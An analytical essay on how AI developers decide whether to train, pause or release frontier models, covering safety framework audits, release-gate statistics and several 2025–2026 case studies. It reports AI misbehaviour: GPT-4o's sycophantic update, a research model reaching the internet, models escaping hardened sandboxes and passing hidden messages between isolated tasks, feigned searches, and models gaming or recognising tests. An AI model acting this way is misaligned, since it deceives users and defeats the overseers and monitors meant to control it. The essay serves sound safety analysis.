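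This kind of reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose five developers each add an independent 2% chance of a catastrophe, for a total risk of 9.6%. Each can truthfully say that if it withdrew, the risk would still be 7.8%. All five can use this argument to continue, even though the risk from these models would be zero if they all stopped.

The argument also assumes that other companies won't change course in response. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives reasons to think they sometimes do. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice once a few recruits had done this. If competitors copy Anthropic's good practices, they might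 also copy some of its delays, and a unilateral pause would then be worth more than the marginal argument suggests. They might equally copy only the inexpensive practices. Nobody has good evidence on how a rival would respond to an expensive pause, and the case for Anthropic's rewrite depends heavily on that response.

### An audit of twelve frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' policies tend to share, including commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published an audit of how much such commitments bind the companies that make them. Its staff scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave the passages it was based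 on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median company | Best existing practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, including who decides | 20% | 75% |
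| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Decisions to go ahead or stop fall mainly under governance, where the gap between the median company and best practice is widest. The median company could improve a good deal there by copying rules that another company already has. Copying would help less in analysis, where even the best practices combined would score only 39%.

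The audit found that the go/no-go rules were weak. For important steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, since most relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Several companies also judged their risks against those of competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

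These scores rate companies' documents, and a company could behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The auditors credited companies for making a commitment, whatever its quality, and other auditors might have scored some passages differently. Comparing a young industry with nuclear power also makes low scores likely. Some scores are now out of date. Anthropic has replaced the policy that scored 34% with one that calls for more public analysis but drops the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. The new policy might score higher on some criteria and lower on others.

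### Overall risk, or one risk at a time

OpenAI's framework mostly checks each kind of danger separately rather than requiring an estimate of the overall risk of releasing a model. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm from hacking, weapons and loss of control, and is still working out how to assess manipulation. It reviews the tier for each category to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its rules for accepting risk don't set a maximum probability of severe harm, either for one category or for all of them together.

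Anthropic's policy requires an overall risk assessment and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. But it sets no limit on the assessed risk, so the executives who approve the report also decide how much risk is acceptable.

An overall assessment is also less useful if it is hard to turn into a number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) on eight main claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Two executives could approve this wording while holding very different estimates of the risk. If one reads the first phrase as 1% and the second as 75%, the chance that a model is misaligned in this way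 and the safeguards would fail is 0.25%. If the other reads them as 10% and 55%, the chance is 4.5%, which is 18 times as high.

Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's rules for accepting risk also don't require anyone to estimate, before a review, how likely a model is to pass. That probability matters for planning. In the release example, the overall chance that a limited release would pay off was 25% because the model might fail its review. A company could follow either framework and still plan a launch as though the model had already passed. It may well estimate the chance of passing elsewhere, such as in its sales forecasts, but the people responsible for safety might never see the figure.

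### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Four episodes show how developers have used their release gates, but not whether anyone involved was prone to the pseudocertainty effect. Researchers detected the effect in experiments by giving different groups the same choice in different words. But the companies made each decision only once, and most of what outsiders know comes from the company's own account.

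In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to launch an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. Keeping the existing version was the sure option, because OpenAI already knew how it behaved. The update was the risky option, because it might please users more but might also go wrong in ways the tests had missed.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed a model before launch. OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, had experts talk to it, checked it for dangerous behaviour, and then gave it to a small number of users. The tests that could block a launch mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. It had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

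The fixed tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some of the experts felt that the model was slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI decided that their impressions did not outweigh the favourable measurements and launched the update.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

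The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was overruling the experts on the basis of the measurements. OpenAI also said its decision was wrong. The launch went badly, but whether the decision was unreasonable when OpenAI made it depends on whether the user trial could have detected the problem.

Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault, and that experts feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. If experts feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is faulty rises from 5% to 14%. If users like 90% of sound updates but only 30% of faulty ones, a favourable trial brings the chance back down to 5%, and OpenAI would have been right to discount the experts. If users like 90% of both, a favourable trial provides no evidence about faults, and the chance stays at 14%.

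The second case is probably closer to what happened. OpenAI judged the trial partly by how often users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and it had also used such clicks to train the update. Training a model to win approval can make it more flattering, and flattery can win approval in the trial too. Both the training and the trial could therefore miss excessive flattery, while the experts' judgments were at least partly independent of user approval. The trial may have looked like strong evidence because it involved real users.

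OpenAI's account leaves out how often its experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. The company had released five major updates to the model in about a year. The more of these updates the experts had doubts about, the less their doubts in April meant.

OpenAI's account also suggests that testing changes separately could mislead reviewers. Several of the changes had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. The company later decided that bad behaviour could block a launch even if the only evidence was an expert's impression, and it added tests for sycophancy. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers, which would have given it a middle option between launching the update to everyone and holding it back.

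### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, and the company could also have released it to everyone or kept it in-house. The limited release was the sure option, with a modest but fairly dependable benefit. A general release would have earned more, but it might have helped attackers.

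Outside evidence on what Anthropic knew is mixed. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but was less sure whether it was much better at finding them in practice. The lead in exploitation makes the decision against general release look sensible, because attackers need working exploits. The uncertainty about finding flaws makes the benefit to the selected organisations less certain, since defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

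Anthropic doesn't seem to have been applying a written threshold. Version 3.4 of its policy has no threshold specifically for hacking, although OpenAI's frameworks have one, and the changes listed for the earlier 2026 versions don't include removing one. The policy allows the company to be more cautious than its commitments require, which Anthropic made explicit in the April 2 version. The company was therefore relying on its own judgement, and other executives with the same policy could have released the model.

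On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so most users could use most of the new abilities. Developers would miss this option if they considered only a limited or a full release.

Soon after the general release, on June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A company that estimates an 80% chance of success for a full release may be considering only the model and its customers, and could easily leave out the risk of a government intervention like this one.

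The two releases together resemble the plan from the first example, in which a company starts small, learns from the trial and then expands. It's hard to tell how much Anthropic learned in those two months, or whether a general release in April would have done harm. The delay may have mattered mainly because it gave the company time to build safeguards.

### OpenAI's September pause

In September 2026, OpenAI had to make one decision about training and another about a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 18, had cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that the upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold, the first of its models to do so.

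After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20 and started again on October 1. It could have kept going under closer supervision while it repaired the training environment. Pausing was the sure option, since the lost time was fairly predictable. Continuing might have caused no loss, but a second escape could have been far more damaging.

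Both options involved losses, and prospect theory predicts that people often gamble to avoid a certain loss. OpenAI accepted the certain loss, which is weak evidence against the prediction, because anyone who thought a second escape was likely enough would have paused regardless of their attitude to risk. The company also chose after the incident, whereas the pseudocertainty effect concerns choices people commit to before they know whether they will pass a gate.

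On September 28, OpenAI decided to delay the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

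The delay probably hurt OpenAI, since it was announced the day before the company's annual developer conference, when many of its customers would have been paying attention. OpenAI also had political reasons to be careful. It had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI might have delayed the model because of a test result, the meeting, or both. Beaumont's report doesn't give a score or threshold that would help distinguish these explanations.

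OpenAI's standard for release also seems to have become stricter while the company was applying it. On the day of the delay, OpenAI published its call for safety documents during training. By November it had introduced separate reviews for moving a model from research to staff use and from staff use to release. During research, a job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞 reported. A central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

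OpenAI used its own strongest models to attack the new training environment. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, the models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings suggest that the tests were demanding, but they are also a reason to doubt that the old environment had been secure, even during the months when nobody noticed a problem.

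A later version of the model reached the public. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis published *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), which ranked GPT-6.2 Astra as one of the two strongest models available. The September delay therefore held up OpenAI's release by weeks but did not stop it. Nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm, because nobody observed the delayed version in public use.

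### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. It did so because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required, Amodei wrote. Without better safeguards, the latest model was more likely to help criminals or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

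Anthropic chose to delay the model's release by six weeks rather than release it with the classifiers it had or offer it to a few trusted customers. It will consider a further delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress. It had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety keeps up with the pace of development.

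Waiting six weeks protects the public from misuse of this model during that time, provided the weights stay secure, but it certainly costs Anthropic revenue. The wider effect on Anthropic's business is uncertain, because the classifiers may still fall short in January and customers may move to a rival in the meantime. An immediate release would have brought in money sooner, but with a greater risk of serious misuse.

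Suppose, as a rough illustration, that releasing the model now is worth 45 if all goes well and releasing it after the delay is worth 40. Serious misuse would make the result −100 in either case, counting harm to people outside the company. If better classifiers would halve the chance of misuse, waiting is better if that chance is currently above about 7%. If they would reduce it by only a fifth, the chance has to be above about 15%. Anthropic therefore had to judge how much the classifiers would improve as well as how bad they were. It has published neither estimate, so outsiders can't check the decision, although they can see that it was costly.

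There is also a strategic reason for the delay. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of rules he wants governments to impose on every developer, including the power to hold back models whose safeguards aren't ready. A company that expects such rules, or hopes to shape them, may gain from delaying first. The problem with the classifiers is still real, but the net cost to Anthropic may be smaller than the lost sales.

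The November delay is the closest of these decisions to the two-stage choice in the experiments. Amodei wrote that the pause had pushed back some launches, so the company had scheduled them before it knew that the classifiers would be good enough. The plans depended on the classifiers meeting that condition, and they then fell short. To find out whether the planners had treated success as certain, one would need to know what probability of passing they had written down beforehand, if any, and whether a different probability would have changed the plan.

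## Fixing rules in advance and stating the overall risk

Planners who know a model's chance of passing its safety review may be less likely to schedule the launch as though it had already passed. A company could make sure planners know this chance by requiring every decision memo at a gate to give the benefits and risks as estimated from the start of the process, next to the figures that assume the model passes. It could also decide how to respond to a bad test result before running the test, when nobody is disappointed yet.

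### A page that counts projects

For the choice between releases worth 30 and 45, such a memo could describe what would happen to 100 similar projects. Suppose the reviewers also estimate that 4% of limited releases and 8% of full releases would seriously harm people outside the company. (These figures are invented too.)

| Out of 100 projects | Limited release planned | Full release planned |
|---|---|---|
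| Fail the gate and ship nothing | 75 | 75 |
| Pass the gate and ship | 25 | 25 |
| Ship and earn the planned amount | 25, earning 30 each | 20, earning 45 each |
| Ship and earn nothing | 0 | 5 |
| Ship and seriously harm outsiders | 1 | 2 |
| Total earned | 750 | 900 |

Readers can understand this page without multiplying probabilities. The 20 successful full releases are 80% of the 25 models that ship and 20% of the 100 that started. A manager who liked the limited release because it seemed guaranteed will see that its column also includes 75 failures.

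At the start of a project, a planned full release has a 2% chance of harming outsiders, but once the company ships the model, the chance is 8%. The first figure is lower only because most of the models never ship, and a company could reduce it further by starting more hopeless projects. A limit on acceptable harm should therefore apply to the models that ship, even though the overall figures are the right ones for comparing plans before the gate.

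As in the 1981 experiment, some members may switch to the full release once they see the overall chances. The full release earns more on average but harms outsiders twice as often, so a table without the harm row would be an argument for that plan rather than a correction of the committee's reasoning.

The 25% chance of passing the gate is an estimate, and a company with few past reviews may only be able to place it between 15% and 40%. That range is precise enough if the company loses the same amount under both plans when it fails the gate, because the chance of passing then doesn't affect which plan has the higher expected value. But if the company loses 3 on reserved computing capacity when a planned full release fails the gate, the full release has the higher expected value only if the chance of passing is above one in three. That threshold is inside the range, so the company can't tell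 which plan is better without a more precise estimate.

### Whether counts improve judgement

In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems such as working out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. People reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems gave probabilities and 46% of the time when they gave counts of women instead. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles also found that counts helped, with about 4% correct answers for probabilities and 24% for counts.

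So counts help a good deal, but about three-quarters of people still get the wrong answer. McDowell and Jacobs also found that people did better with either format when they had a visual aid or when the problem directly stated how often two things happened together. The page above directly states the number of projects that both pass the gate and succeed.

Using counts instead of percentages also makes people less likely to judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake closer to the one in release planning. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second percentage can't be higher than the first, but 65% of people gave a higher figure for it. When asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did.

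All of these experiments tested estimates. A committee might read the page, understand that only 20 projects in 100 succeed, and choose the same plan as before. Finding out whether counts change the choice would take an experiment like the one with three memos.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

The row on harm is the hardest to fill in. Safety testers often pick prompts that provoke bad behaviour, so their results are little help in estimating how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI estimates this. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write a reply in place of the earlier model's. Another model checks these new replies for misbehaviour, and the share it flags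 is the forecast. After the release, the researchers measure the same share in real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about tools. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. The method also predicted well whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among 13 cases of forbidden content where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12, while OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts got it right in 7.

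However, a much simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one, was nearly as accurate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no more accurate on average. It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 cases. But a committee learns which rates have changed only after the release, so it can't know beforehand when to prefer the simulation.

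The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They calculate that without these differences the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the problem may well be fixable. They finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but only after a method update that came later than the model's launch.

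Simulated conversations have a clear advantage over conventional tests because models seldom recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. Simulations are therefore a useful addition to gates that a model could pass by recognising them as tests.

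The simulation can't find rare disasters. OpenAI puts the limit at behaviour that occurs about once in 200,000 messages, which would still happen 5,000 times a day on a service that handles a billion messages a day. The company therefore uses the simulation alongside adversarial testing, and says the simulation has already informed some of its deployment decisions. The forecasts also depend on people using the new model much as they used the old one, which is doubtful for a model that can do a lot more.

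AI agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing, and it would be dangerous to let an unreleased model act on the real ones. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses of these tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model then tried to pick the real session out of a pair, and at first it chose wrong only 11.6% of the time. After the second model got access to a copy of the code and records of earlier responses, the third chose wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

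Outsiders can make rougher forecasts using public data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. That would be accurate enough for a regulator to notice if a developer's forecast were ten times too low, at least for chat.

### Managers who ignored their own rules

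No one has to act on a forecast. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) looked for ways to get managers to drop a failing product. Senior executives decided whether to launch a product and later received bad news about it. The case was an earlier version of the truck valve case used by Biyalogorsky and colleagues. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, between 45% and 100% of the executives kept the product, depending on the condition, compared with 14 of 41 (34%) in the control group.

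The 1997 study tested five remedies. Giving the executives better information did little, and so did having them write their own stopping rule at launch, which some of them ignored when it applied. A stopping rule set for them worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the second decision worked slightly better still. No remedy brought commitment down to the control group's level.

The two kinds of rule in this experiment differed in who wrote them. AI developers' safety frameworks are rules that companies write for themselves, the kind that had little effect here. The comparison isn't exact, because readers will complain if a company breaks a published framework, while executives in the experiment could drop a private rule without objection. Still, the result suggests that a rule from a regulator, an insurer or a customer's contract may hold better than an identical one from the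 developer.

Even a rule set from outside can backfire when a result narrowly misses it. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave MBA students another version of the valve case. All of them learned that the product's market share had slipped to 23.75%, and some also learned that it needed at least 25%. Of the students given this minimum, 72.6% kept the product, compared with 50.8% of the others. Among students who had played no part in the launch, the figures were 68.8% and 35.5%. In a second version, the minimum was 10% and the actual share was 9.5%. Of the students given the minimum, 60% kept the product, compared with 43% of the others, a difference that could more easily be due to chance.

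Most of the students who had a rule requiring them to stop continued anyway. Liang thinks the rule became a goal in itself, one that seemed within reach. Students who had the rule also judged the product's performance less harshly than students without it. Some of them may have been reasoning sensibly. A manager could infer from a 25% minimum that the company would accept 25%, and 23.75% would then look less terrible than it would with no standard for comparison.

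Release committees will face many near misses of this kind, because test results are noisy. Suppose a rule allows a model to misbehave in at most 1% of test cases, and it misbehaves in 11 of 1,000. The committee will be tempted to treat 1.1% as practically 1%. There is some statistical justification for this, since a model with a true rate of 1% would do at least this badly over 40% of the time. The rule should therefore state in advance whether an uncertain result passes. For instance, it could require the top of the 95% confidence interval to be below 1%, which would allow no more than about three failures in 1,000 cases, so 11 would be well over the limit.

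Replacing the decision-maker doesn't always help. An article in strategy+business describes four experiments in which replacements who felt some connection with the previous decision-maker, even just a shared birthday, repeated the bad choices. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) reports an exception to the earlier advice. Participants who first saw the project as a real option, meaning a small investment that buys the right to continue or stop later, took later bad news more seriously, and in that case it was better to keep the same person. A gate memo could encourage this attitude by listing, at the first stage, the results that would end the project.

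### Stricter thresholds for repeated tests

Clinical trials have a well-developed way of dealing with people who keep looking at the results. Suppose a drug does nothing. If researchers test it once, at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it has some effect. If they analyse the data five times as patients accumulate, and stop as soon as one analysis is significant, that chance rises to about 14%. (It would be 23% if the five analyses used separate patients, but each one includes the data from those before it.)

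Trial designers therefore agree on a stricter threshold before the trial starts. Under a method Stuart Pocock published in 1977, a trial with five equally spaced analyses can declare a significant result at any of them only if the p-value is below 0.0158, instead of 0.05. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Another common method, by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, makes it extremely hard to stop at the first analysis by requiring a p-value below about 0.000005, but its threshold for the last analysis is about 0.041, close to the usual 0.05.

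The same idea would limit the harm from retries, which give a dangerous model several chances to pass. A false positive here is a dangerous model that passes. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 5% of test scenarios and a safe one in 0.5%, and each attempt uses 100 new scenarios.

| Failures allowed per attempt | Dangerous model passes first attempt | Dangerous model passes within five | Safe model passes first attempt | Safe model passes within five |
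|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.7% | 17% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| None | 0.6% | 2.9% | 61% | 99% |

A company that wants to keep the chance of passing a dangerous model below 5% can allow one failure if it tests only once. If it wants up to five attempts, it must allow no failures in any of them. A safe model will then often need a second attempt, so the extra attempts delay the company without increasing the risk to the public.

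An honest count of attempts has to include informal ones. A team that tests privately until the model passes has already used up its allowance before the official attempt. It is harder to decide whether to restart the count after a patch. A successful patch would justify restarting, but nobody knows whether the patch worked until the test is over, so it is safer to keep counting. Counting every attempt and setting a stricter threshold limit the damage from lucky passes, but they don't help with faults that the test scenarios can't reveal.

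### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, proposed rules of this kind for dangerous abilities in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a certain ability, and to delay release or even development if they are not. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to keep ordinary users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model.

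Karnofsky's main argument is that people who disagree about the future can agree on such rules. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to help make a weapon loses nothing by promising to be careful if it ever can. The developer avoids slowing down for dangers that may not exist, and it has a reason to prepare safeguards early because it may otherwise have to wait for them.

People can agree on the commitment because nobody has to say how likely its condition is, but the company needs that probability to decide how much to prepare. Suppose building the safeguards now would cost 10, while waiting would cost 40 if the ability appears and nothing if it doesn't. Preparing now is cheaper on average if the chance of the ability appearing is above 25%. Two people who sign the same commitment can still disagree about whether to prepare now, because one may put the chance above 25% and the other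 below it.

Several developers had adopted early commitments before Karnofsky's paper, and some have since taken effect. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when Astra reached its highest threshold for hacking. But Anthropic dropped the most demanding commitment, to pause, before it ever had to keep it. So far, companies have kept commitments to add safeguards more reliably than the commitment to pause.

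### Objections and replies

Thresholds go out of date. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools and other systems it works with. A company could test a model in March, connect it to better tools in June, and have a more dangerous product without changing the model. Giving each test result an expiry date, and repeating the test whenever the tools change, would deal with much of this problem. It wouldn't help with dangers that have no threshold, such as hacking, for which Anthropic's policy sets none.

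Publishing a threshold also gives developers a target, and a team under pressure may train a model to do well on the test without making it safer. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the test material from the people who train the model and replacing it often. Forecasts from real conversations are harder to game than a fixed list of questions, and comparing them with real use after release would expose a model that had only learned the test. The public would already have the model by then, so the comparison would do more to deter gaming in the next release than to protect users of the current one.

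The history of Anthropic's pause commitment supports the complaint that companies rewrite their rules when the rules become hard to keep. Defenders reply that unchangeable rules would be worse, since the first versions were bound to contain mistakes, and Karnofsky expected companies to revise theirs. Both points are right, and an amendment rule could address both. A company could apply stricter thresholds immediately but looser ones only to models whose testing hasn't begun. It could then correct mistakes without loosening a threshold for a model that had just failed to meet it. However, the company could also repeal the amendment rule unless someone outside the company had the power to object.

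The last objection comes from the experiments on two-stage choices. People writing a commitment that begins "if the model turns out to have this ability" have to imagine that the condition has been met when they choose, as the students did in the 1981 game. In the earlier choice between a proper repair and a quick fix, prospect theory predicted that this framing would favour the quick fix.

Deciding later isn't obviously better, because by then the team has a launch date, a budget and a favourable first impression to defend. The team can at least check easily for framing effects by writing the same plan out for 100 projects, 25 of which have the fault. The repair costs 30 each time, or 750 in total. The quick fix costs 45 in each of the 20 projects where it fails, or 900 in total. If the team prefers the quick fix when it reads the "if" version but the repair when it reads the counts, it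 knows that framing is affecting its choice while it can still change the commitment.

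## Independent reviewers, waiting periods and reversible release

A team that rewrites its own plan may notice a framing effect, but it still has an interest in keeping its launch date. The company or a regulator could instead give the decision to an independent reviewer, require a waiting period, or design the release so that a mistake does less damage.

### Answering for the reasoning or the result

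An independent reviewer hasn't spent a year on the model, so they have less to justify by approving it. Independent review is therefore mainly a remedy for escalation of commitment. In the 1997 experiment by Boulding and colleagues, replacing the decision-maker reduced escalation somewhat. Independent review does less to correct pseudocertainty. A reviewer who reads that a limited release earns 30 for certain "if the model passes" can overlook that condition as easily as the person who wrote the memo, unless someone asks for the overall chances.

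A reviewer's judgment also depends on what they are held accountable for. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people put less money into a failing product when they expected others to judge how they had made the decision rather than how it turned out. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it, and they must expect to explain it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they can't guess. When people can guess what their audience wants to hear, they tend to say it, and a reviewer who answers to a chief executive with a public launch date can easily guess that the executive wants the release approved.

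However, judging only the reasoning can make forecasts less accurate. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time.

Unlike forecasters, safety reviewers often don't learn soon whether they were right, so judging them by results would mostly reward luck. A company could judge a reviewer's decision by its reasoning and score any numerical forecast in it, such as how often the model will misbehave, against what happens after release.

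### When a second checker makes the first less careful

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80 of 100 dangerous models and misses 20. Two reviewers who are equally careful and err independently would together miss 4. But if each relies on the other and catches 60, they would together miss 16, even if their errors are still independent. If each catches fewer than about 55, the pair would miss more than the 20 missed by a single careful reviewer, because 0.45 × 0.45 is slightly more than 0.20.

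People check less carefully when they trust an earlier check. Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues (2023) had 42 people look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that a robot had already inspected. After seeing that the robot was usually right, the second group found an average of 3.3 of the defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2 of the same defects. A safety reviewer who reads only what an automated monitor has flagged is in much the same position as the second group.

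A second check is also often less independent than the rules require. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for most of these doses, but the second nurse worked independently in only about 1% of those cases. Usually one nurse told the other what to expect. The required checks were not associated with fewer errors, but checks that nurses chose to make were, possibly because nurses chose them when they had doubts.

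Release reviewers could record their conclusions before seeing anyone else's. A company could also occasionally include models with known faults among those under review and count how many each reviewer catches, as airports do when they show screeners fake images of weapons. It would then know whether a second reviewer was helping to catch faults.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In the past, external evaluators mainly tested the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do harm while only staff are using it, for example by trying to corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and testing the model alone can't reveal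 gaps in those procedures.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun working with access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive details.

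METR published several reviews that autumn, under different terms:

| Subject of METR's review | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Veto or redact anything | Nothing |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 before release | The model, through a programming interface, and some company information | Review and edit a summary, which METR then approved | Not stated |
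| How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the terms that gave Anthropic the most control, yet lost no material. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but had to leave out most of its best evidence. The better access probably led to the omissions, because deeper access turns up more information that a competitor could use. Readers of METR's review have to trust its judgement more, but they know that they are doing so.

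METR's access led it to disagree with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had judged its models to be below its threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. METR published the review on November 5, five days before Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. The review may have influenced that decision, but no public evidence shows this.

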